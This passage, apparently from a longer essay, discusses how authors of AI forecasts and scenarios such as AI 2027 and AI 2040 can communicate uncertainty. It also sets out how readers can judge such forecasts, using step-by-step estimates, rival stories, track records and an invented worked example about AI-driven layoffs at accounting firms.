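Experiments on inflation forecasts support showing a forecast's range, since fan charts made people's own ranges more realistic. Authors can do the same in prose. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a follow-up to *AI 2040*, estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power would make an "intelligence explosion" six times slower, and gives an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 in brackets right after the estimate.

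### Several scenarios

A range is easy to forget after fifty pages about 2029. Authors can keep other dates in mind by telling other stories. The forecaster above might write three:

- a fast one in which the milestone arrives before 2030 (29%)
- a middle one in which it arrives between 2030 and 2034 (41%)
- a slow one in which it arrives later or not at all (30%).

Fast and slow scenarios should also have different causes. If the slow scenario is just the fast one with every date moved back, readers learn nothing about what might cause a delay. The slow scenario could instead involve a chip shortage or a technical method that stops working.

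Most published sets of AI scenarios don't work like this. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five scenarios, ranging from a new AI winter (a slump in progress and investment) to an intelligence explosion. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), also has five, which combine six major uncertainties in different ways. It notes that the scenarios aren't mutually exclusive and that the real future will include elements of each. That suits officials who want to test a policy against varied conditions, but not a forecast, because 100% probability can't be split among scenarios that overlap.

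Adding scenarios can also backfire. After Philip Tetlock's experts worked through several scenarios, they gave probabilities that summed to well over one, so authors should list their probabilities together and make sure they sum to 100%. They should also describe the slow scenario in a fair amount of detail, or readers will find the fast one more believable just because it is described more fully.

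The main objection to including alternative scenarios is that they take a long time to write. The AI Futures Project spent most of its time for a year on *AI 2040*. But it also advises people testing policies that even a one-page scenario is better than none. Two one-page alternatives would have shown readers of *AI 2027* that its authors took later dates seriously.

### Probabilities at branches

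When a scenario splits into branches, readers need to know the probability of each one given the events before it, because two endings presented without probabilities look equally likely.

A conditional probability can mislead readers who forget its condition. In a summary of an interview about *AI 2040*, Rodriguez and Cox report that its authors give their plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. His overall estimate must be higher, because he considers every alternative more dangerous than the plan, but someone who remembers only the 15% might think he gives humanity an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe overall.

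Suppose the plan has a 10% chance of adoption, and the risk of catastrophe without it is 40% (an invented figure). The total risk is then

0.1 × 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 37.5%.

If an author prints all three inputs at the branch, readers can do this calculation themselves and replace any number they disagree with. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers do this.

### Models and invention

In a scenario, a carefully modelled number looks the same on the page as one the author made up to make the story vivid. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* concedes this, calling it "awkward" to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" and noting that readers can't tell which details the rest of the story depends on.

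Authors could mark passages in the margin as modelled, judged or invented. In *AI 2027*, the computing figures would have been marked as modelled, the AI's goals as judged, and most of the dialogue as invented. Readers shouldn't take "modelled" to mean reliable, because a model can be mostly guesswork. A short note on each model could explain whether its uncertainty comes from poor understanding of a process, uncertain inputs or a lack of data, as Budescu and colleagues recommend.

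The closest experiments concern health advice. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, showed Americans a graphic about whether eye protection reduces the spread of Covid. People told that the evidence was "low" quality trusted it a quarter of a standard deviation less than people told nothing about its quality, and they thought eye protection was less effective. So readers can respond to frank labels in the right direction, but the study can't show whether they responded by the right amount. Green and Brock's experiment with fact and fiction suggests that labels may have less effect in a story.

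### Keeping a record

Readers can judge forecasters better if they can see what the forecasters used to think. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, posts dated updates on its blog, and Timewell reports that *AI 2040* has a public changelog with entries as late as 23 September 2026. But people who know only the title may never find these records. In a comment on the blog, one reader told Kokotajlo that many people associated him with high confidence in 2027, and suggested putting a tracker of the changing forecast on the front page.

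A tracker needs some explanation, since the passage of time alone can move a forecast later. For example, if three years passed without the milestone and the forecaster learned nothing else, the forecast with a median at the start of 2032 would lose its early dates, and its median would move to the end of 2033. A journalist might report this as a delay of almost two years, although the forecaster's view had not otherwise changed.

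Grading forecasts is just as useful as revising them. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Publishing the misses is admirable, but readers can learn little from a hit rate without knowing how probable each forecast was said to be. 33 full hits would show serious overconfidence if the report had given each forecast an 80% chance, but would be about right if it had given each a 50% chance.

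Graders also have some freedom in how they judge forecasts, especially their own. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, an outsider's assessment of a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, limits this freedom by stating in advance what evidence would change each verdict. Scenario authors could do the same when they publish.

### Testing a draft

All of these labels can fail if readers misunderstand or ignore them, and authors have trouble noticing this because they already know what they meant. Freiberger and Thomas (2023), in *Be clear, be trustworthy*, quote Spiegelhalter's advice to check that people "are getting the right impression". GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* sets some precedent by including commissioned research on how the public perceived the scenarios.

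In his experiments, Budescu asked people what probability the authors had in mind, rather than whether they agreed with it. This is also the right question for testing a scenario. Scenario authors could show a draft to 100 people outside their field and ask, "What chance do the authors give this of happening by the end of 2029?" If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average will be accurate to within about 5 points. If the authors' figure is 29% and the average answer is 60%, the draft needs revising.

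They could also give another 100 people a plain summary. If those readers answer 35%, the story or design has caused most of the error. This test might take a few days, and it would check whether readers understood the 29% forecast, but not whether the forecast is good.

### The case for concrete stories

Authors might still worry that probabilities and caveats will spoil what makes scenarios valuable. The AI Futures Project argues that many AI policies sound good in the abstract but stop seeming workable when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they succeed. For example, governments might promise to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI. Someone writing that story has to name the new jobs, and may then notice that AI could do those too.

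*AI 2040* found a problem of this kind in its own plan, which was for the United States and China to agree to a pause before AI could outperform the best programmers. Writing the story revealed that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist. The project then added a crash programme to develop it, which also changed its view of what governments should do now.

This is a strong argument for writing scenarios, though it rests on examples rather than experiments. It doesn't depend on the scenario being probable, because a plan that needs nonexistent technology is flawed whether the scenario has a 50% or a 1% chance of happening. The project also acknowledges that writing a detailed story can make the writers overconfident, and recommends outside reviewers and policies that would work in many futures.

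Concrete claims are also easier to check. Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade *AI 2027* because they had made many specific predictions in it. A prediction with a date and a probability is easier to grade than one with only a date.

The aims do conflict when authors want to change minds. In Kerr and colleagues' nuclear experiment, people who read the persuasive text supported a new power station more than those who read the balanced one, even though they trusted the text less. The researchers didn't measure support beforehand, so the persuasive text may have raised it or the balanced text may have lowered it. People's intentions to get vaccinated showed no such difference. Still, an author who follows Blastland's rules will leave some readers less convinced.

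Hedging can also make a forecast harder to read and remember. People found that the balanced vaccine text, which was longer, took slightly more effort to read. A title with a single year is much easier to remember than one with a range, and a subtitle can't fully fix that. Authors who choose the single year give up some accuracy to get more attention.

Scenario writers may think exaggerating a real danger is justified because ignoring it would be worse. In the comments on his project's blog, Kokotajlo described a double bind in which some people accused him of panicking and others accused him of not acting as if he believed his own forecast. But writers can make a low probability sound less reassuring without exaggerating the risk. Juanchich and colleagues cite a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told it had "a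 small probability".

If a 10% chance of catastrophe justifies drastic action, authors can state that probability and then argue for the action. Homeowners buy fire insurance even though the chance of a fire in any year is well under 1%. Kerr and colleagues point out that a text could include all the balanced information and still openly make a recommendation, although they didn't test such a text. Readers could then reject the recommendation without misunderstanding the forecast, or accept it without believing the catastrophe is probable.

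## How much should a reader discount for presentation?

No fixed discount for presentation can be right, because it lowers a reader's belief in anything well presented, regardless of how much the presentation influenced her. Suppose she finishes a polished website about the future and feels that its main claim has a 40% chance of coming true. If she halves her estimate because design and storytelling can raise belief, she ends up at 20% whether they raised hers a lot or not at all.

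Halving the probability in a polished forecast also makes a reader's conclusion depend on how the forecast is worded. If a site gives AI a 60% chance of passing some milestone by 2030, halving that leaves her with a 30% chance that it passes. If an equally polished site words the same forecast as a 40% chance of not passing, halving that leaves a 20% chance that AI doesn't pass, and so an 80% chance that it does.

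The size of the effect varies too. In Dragicevic and Jansen's replications, adding a chart did not make a claim about a drug more persuasive, and Song and colleagues found that cartoon bars made charts less credible. A reader who discounts a forecast for its presentation when the presentation had no influence will trust the forecast too little.

People who try to correct for an influence may also overshoot. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) brought certain personality traits to people's minds, then asked them to make a seemingly unrelated judgement. The judgements leaned towards those traits, but leaned the other way when the researchers reminded people of the first task. Many experiments of this type have failed to replicate, so this is only weak evidence.

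A uniform correction does make sense for someone whose errors have been measured. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that images of blood cells showed a sign of cancer. They were far too confident. When they said 90%, they should have said roughly 65%, and when they said 10%, roughly 35%. They then practised with an AI that was 94% accurate. Some saw AI probabilities that were more cautious than its accuracy justified, and only they were better calibrated when later tested without it. When they said 90% in that test, they should have said roughly 77%.

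These people probably improved partly by becoming more cautious about everything. But that kind of correction raises low probabilities as well as lowering high ones. The researchers also had 100 answers from each person to measure the original error, while someone who has read one scenario has no comparable data.

### A procedure

Instead of applying a discount, a reader can work out what the evidence supports and compare that with how convinced she feels:

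1. Before reading, write down a probability for the claim.
2. After reading, restate the claim in one plain sentence.
3. Separate what the claim needs from details that only illustrate it.
4. List the steps the claim needs.
5. Estimate the chance of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened.
6. Write a short rival story that ends differently, then revise the estimates.
7. Check how the authors' earlier forecasts turned out.
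8. Go back to the first probability and update it for each new piece of evidence, using odds.

In January 2027, our reader finds *Empty Desks*, a scenario invented for this example. In the story, an AI auditor named Ledger passes its first official inspection in 2028, a senior partner resigns in tears, and by Christmas 2030 one of the world's four largest accounting firms has halved its staff. The site has an animated chart of desks going dark. *Empty Desks* gives its main claim a 50% chance.

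### Before reading

She reads the claim in the subtitle and writes down a probability of 5%, because firms that large rarely shrink so fast. After she reads the site, 40% seems about right to her.

If she hadn't written down the 5%, she might now think she had always expected something like this. This error is similar to *hindsight bias*, in which people who learn how something turned out think they knew it all along. Roese and Vohs (2012) warn that new ways of visualizing data may make hindsight bias worse. The parallel isn't exact, because a scenario's outcome hasn't happened, but writing down a number takes only seconds.

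The forecast's 50% could also anchor the reader's own estimate. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that even experts shifted their estimates toward a number someone had given them, and that they shifted less after listing arguments against it. A reader who has already made her own estimate can compare it with the forecast's.

### The claim and its steps

The claim is that by the end of 2030 at least one of the four largest accounting firms will employ no more than half as many people as at the start of 2027. It could come true without Ledger, the tearful partner or Christmas, but three other things have to happen unless a firm shrinks for some unrelated reason, such as selling its consulting business or collapsing in a scandal as Arthur Andersen did in 2002. If the story's route fails, she sees a 3% chance that one of these other causes makes the claim true.

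| Step | First estimate | After writing a rival story |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do most of a large firm's routine work by 2029 | 80% | 80% |
| Regulators and clients accept this in time | 60% | 50% |
| At least one firm halves its staff by the end of 2030 | 50% | 30% |
| All three | 24% | 12% |
| Total, including other routes | 26% | 15% |

Some evidence suggests that splitting a forecast into parts helps. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) describes an April 2019 experiment in which 96 people forecast whether, within 30 days, Theresa May would call an election, Coca-Cola's chief executive would announce a cannabis drink, and Rafael Nadal would play in a hard-court tournament. Participants also estimated how likely each of the three was to succeed, and what chance of success each would want before acting.

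The researchers combined these last two answers using four formulas. Three produced better forecasts than people's direct answers. The fourth did worse because it assumed people always act when their chances are good enough, which made nearly all its forecasts 0% or 100%.

The forecasts still weren't good. The researchers graded them with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. About half of the combined forecasts scored worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

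When Gomez and colleagues asked for a direct forecast again after participants had thought about the steps, 69% gave the same answer as before. Our reader should therefore do the multiplication and take the result seriously, since just thinking about the steps may leave her forecast at 40%.

### A rival story

In her rival story, AI makes audits much cheaper, so companies buy more of them. Regulators insist that people check the AI's work. The firms do shrink, but mostly by hiring fewer graduates, which takes ten years. After writing this, she lowers two of her estimates, and the total falls from 26% to 15%.

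*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) provides the best-known support for this step. Students with strong views on the death penalty read studies of whether it deters murder. According to *How to overcome bias* (Stafford, 2017), the researchers told some students to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", like a judge or juror. These students still rated studies more highly when they agreed with the results. The researchers told others to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had "produced results on the other side of the issue", and these students showed no such bias.

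Readers may not usually be as biased as those students. An earlier version of the experiment had found that mixed evidence made people's views more extreme, but in three large experiments, Guess and Coppock (2020) found that people generally moved a little towards the evidence, whatever they had thought before. Lord and colleagues' question is still useful. *Empty Desks* reports a trial in which an AI found more accounting errors than human teams did. Our reader can ask whether she would trust a trial of the same size by the same company if the AI had lost.

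In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) tested how rival stories affect people's probability estimates. They recruited 115 baseball fans early in the 1993 season, gave them information on the seven teams in a division, and asked how likely the Montreal Expos were to finish first. Some fans first had to explain how the Expos might have won, and some then had to explain how another team might have.

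| What fans explained first | Average chance given to the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by another team they chose | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Marlins win | 64% |

Explaining one plausible rival outcome was enough to remove most or all of the effect. But explaining a win by the Marlins, a brand-new team that nobody expected to win, hardly helped. A rival story therefore has to be believable to the reader, but it doesn't have to be the exact opposite of the original. In another of Hirt and Markman's experiments, people who explained a narrow win and then a convincing win by the same football team were also less biased than those who explained only the convincing win.

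The rival stories brought fans back to 46%, but that figure may be wrong too. Fans who had explained nothing ranked the Phillies slightly above the Expos on average. If they also gave the Phillies at least 46%, they left at most 8% for the other five teams combined. So a rival story may remove the belief that a scenario added without correcting the reader's original errors. The fans also wrote the first explanation themselves, whereas someone reading a scenario gets an explanation that another person wrote, probably better.

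Thinking of one good alternative to a forecast scenario works better than listing many. In experiments on beliefs that persist after a debunking, people who had to list many reasons for a different outcome held the original belief more strongly than people who listed only a few, apparently because they took the difficulty of the task as a sign that the alternative was unlikely.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) found in *Are You Really Sure?* that thinking of reasons they might be wrong brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, but people found it demanding and liked it less than other methods. Better-calibrated confidence also led people to reject good advice from an AI less often, but they accepted bad advice about as often as before. Readers who are realistic about their own judgement may therefore still believe a source that is wrong.

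### The authors' record and the final update

Suppose *Empty Desks* grades 40 earlier forecasts by the same team. Ten of the events happened, and the team had called six of them likely. Thirty didn't happen, and the team had called twelve of them likely. Only a third of the "likely" events happened, so the reader shouldn't adopt the paper's 50%. But the team had given that label to 60% of the events that happened and 40% of those that didn't, so its prediction has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 and is mild evidence for the claim.

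The only other thing she learned from the site was the result of the trial. She thinks that result is 2.5 times as probable if a big firm is going to halve its staff as it is if none will. The authors presumably relied on the trial as well, so she counts their judgement as 1.2 instead of 1.5 to avoid using the same evidence twice. Her original 5% is odds of 1 to 19, so her new odds are

1/19 × 2.5 × 1.2 = 3/19,

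or about 14%.

This is close to the 15% she got from the steps. Both figures depend on her own judgement, so their agreement shows only that she has been consistent. If her three step estimates were each off by up to 10 points, the total could be anywhere from 8% to 24%, and even 24% is well below the 40% she felt after reading. The evidence she can name justifies a rise of about 10 points, but she has given no reason for the other 25. Presentation is the most likely explanation, unless she can think of something else she learned.

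A second reader who also started at 5% might dislike the animated desks so much that he ignores the whole site and stays at 5%. His estimate would then be about 10 points too low because it leaves out the trial's results, which polished presentation doesn't make any less true.

Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on people reading a scenario. The closest recent test used AI forecasters. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, noticed that AI systems often gather evidence, discuss it in prose and then give a probability without showing where it came from. They made the systems calculate a starting probability, list factors it didn't cover, assign each a likelihood ratio and multiply. They tested this on up to 831 questions settled in April and May 2026.

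With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the average Brier score on questions from two prediction markets fell from 0.134 to 0.123 for Polymarket and from 0.103 to 0.087 for Kalshi. Some of the improvement came from better starting probabilities, such as those calculated from share prices. The method hardly helped on Polymarket's sports questions. AI scenarios rarely have a good model to start from, so the method might not help them much either.

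Comparing two estimates is useful because they often disagree. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven AI models gave the same probability when they answered a question directly as when they broke it into cases. Two models' answers agreed to within about 2 percentage points on average, but others had inconsistencies that persisted when the researchers reworded the questions. Which answer was more trustworthy depended on the model. A person whose two estimates disagree likewise can't assume that the one with more arithmetic is better.

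Practice may help more than any single exercise. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that brief training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in the forecasting tournaments that Tetlock helped to lead. Sellier et al. (2019) found that training against bias carried over to a later business case, apparently because people did less to confirm their first idea. Participants in these studies had training and often feedback, which someone following a list of instructions at home doesn't have.

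### Multiplying too many steps

A sceptical reader can misuse the list of steps to make almost anything look unlikely. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. He gave each a 50% chance, which put Trump's chance of winning at about 2%. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that after Trump had passed four of the stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two. Prediction markets gave Trump a 74% chance, and he won the nomination.

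Yudkowsky describes three mistakes that make such estimates too low. People forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened, overlook other routes to the outcome, and avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%.

Even people who know about the first mistake find it hard to avoid. If our reader imagines a world in which regulators and clients have accepted AI audits by 2029, she should also imagine what else would probably be true there. AI may have improved faster than she expected, and rival firms may already be cutting their prices. Her 30% for the last step has to apply to that world, which may be very different from her own.

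The third mistake gets worse as the list gets longer. Suppose the story's route has a true probability of 12%, and someone splits it into ten steps. The steps' probabilities would have to average about 81%. If he gives no step more than 70% because anything higher feels overconfident, his estimate for the whole route will be below 3%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* warns that such arguments may be especially persuasive to readers who have just learned about the conjunction fallacy.

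Yudkowsky's example of extreme misuse was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman replied that he had estimated each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and had left out other routes because he thought they were much less likely. He also wanted to see more examples of the method's results before anyone called it a fallacy. He has a point, because the multiplication is correct and only the inputs can be wrong. Using three or four steps instead of thirty leaves less room for errors to build up, and comparing the result with a direct estimate can reveal a large error.

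The opposite mistake is to list many separate ways that something could happen. If ten independent routes each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is about 40%. A reader who is unwilling to go below 5% for any route will find almost any disaster likely if the list is long enough.

### Exact numbers in plain reports

The style of a plain report full of technical terms and exact figures also persuades people, though readers who distrust polished websites may prefer it. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes experiments by Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer. People thought someone who answered a question with "2,611 miles" was more confident than someone who answered "2,600 miles". In a price-guessing game, 163 people choosing advisers for later rounds preferred those who had suggested figures like $63 to those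 who had suggested $60. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* points out that a charlatan could exploit this.

Like polish, precision can be real evidence. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's more precise estimates tended to be more accurate. According to Zhang and Schwarz (2013), exact numbers stop influencing people who doubt that the source is competent or trying to be helpful. But this offers little protection against a serious-looking report, because its style suggests competence and an intent to help.

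A reader can check whether a forecast's precision is justified by looking at its inputs. If a report gives a 37.4% chance, and one of the inputs is a guess that could as easily have been 20% as 60%, the last digit is meaningless. So is the last digit of the 14.6% that our reader calculates before rounding.

Giving an exact figure doesn't have to mean claiming great certainty, though. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, argues that a forecaster who thinks the chance of a famine is 12% should say 12%, since rounding it or calling it "pretty unlikely" throws away information. The forecaster can separately explain how easily new information would change the figure. A reader should therefore judge a precise number by that explanation and the forecaster's record, and not discount it for being precise.

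### The scenarios that reach a reader

Even if a reader judges each scenario perfectly, she sees only those that spread. Suppose people write 1,000 scenarios about AI, and 50 of them end in disaster. If 40% of the disaster scenarios reach her but only 2% of the rest do, she will see 20 that end in disaster and 19 that don't. About half of the scenarios she reads will end in disaster, compared with 5% of those people wrote.

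The number of scenarios a reader has seen with a given ending is therefore poor evidence for that ending. Ten articles about the same scenario add even less, unless their writers checked it independently. But a scenario's popularity isn't a reason to reject it, because its arguments and data would be just as good if nobody had read it.

Selection also affects forecasters' records. If 200 people each made ten yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin, about 11 of them would get at least eight right, and readers would be likely to hear about those 11. Predictions are better evidence when people were already watching them before the results came in. *AI 2027*, for example, was famous long before its authors graded it.
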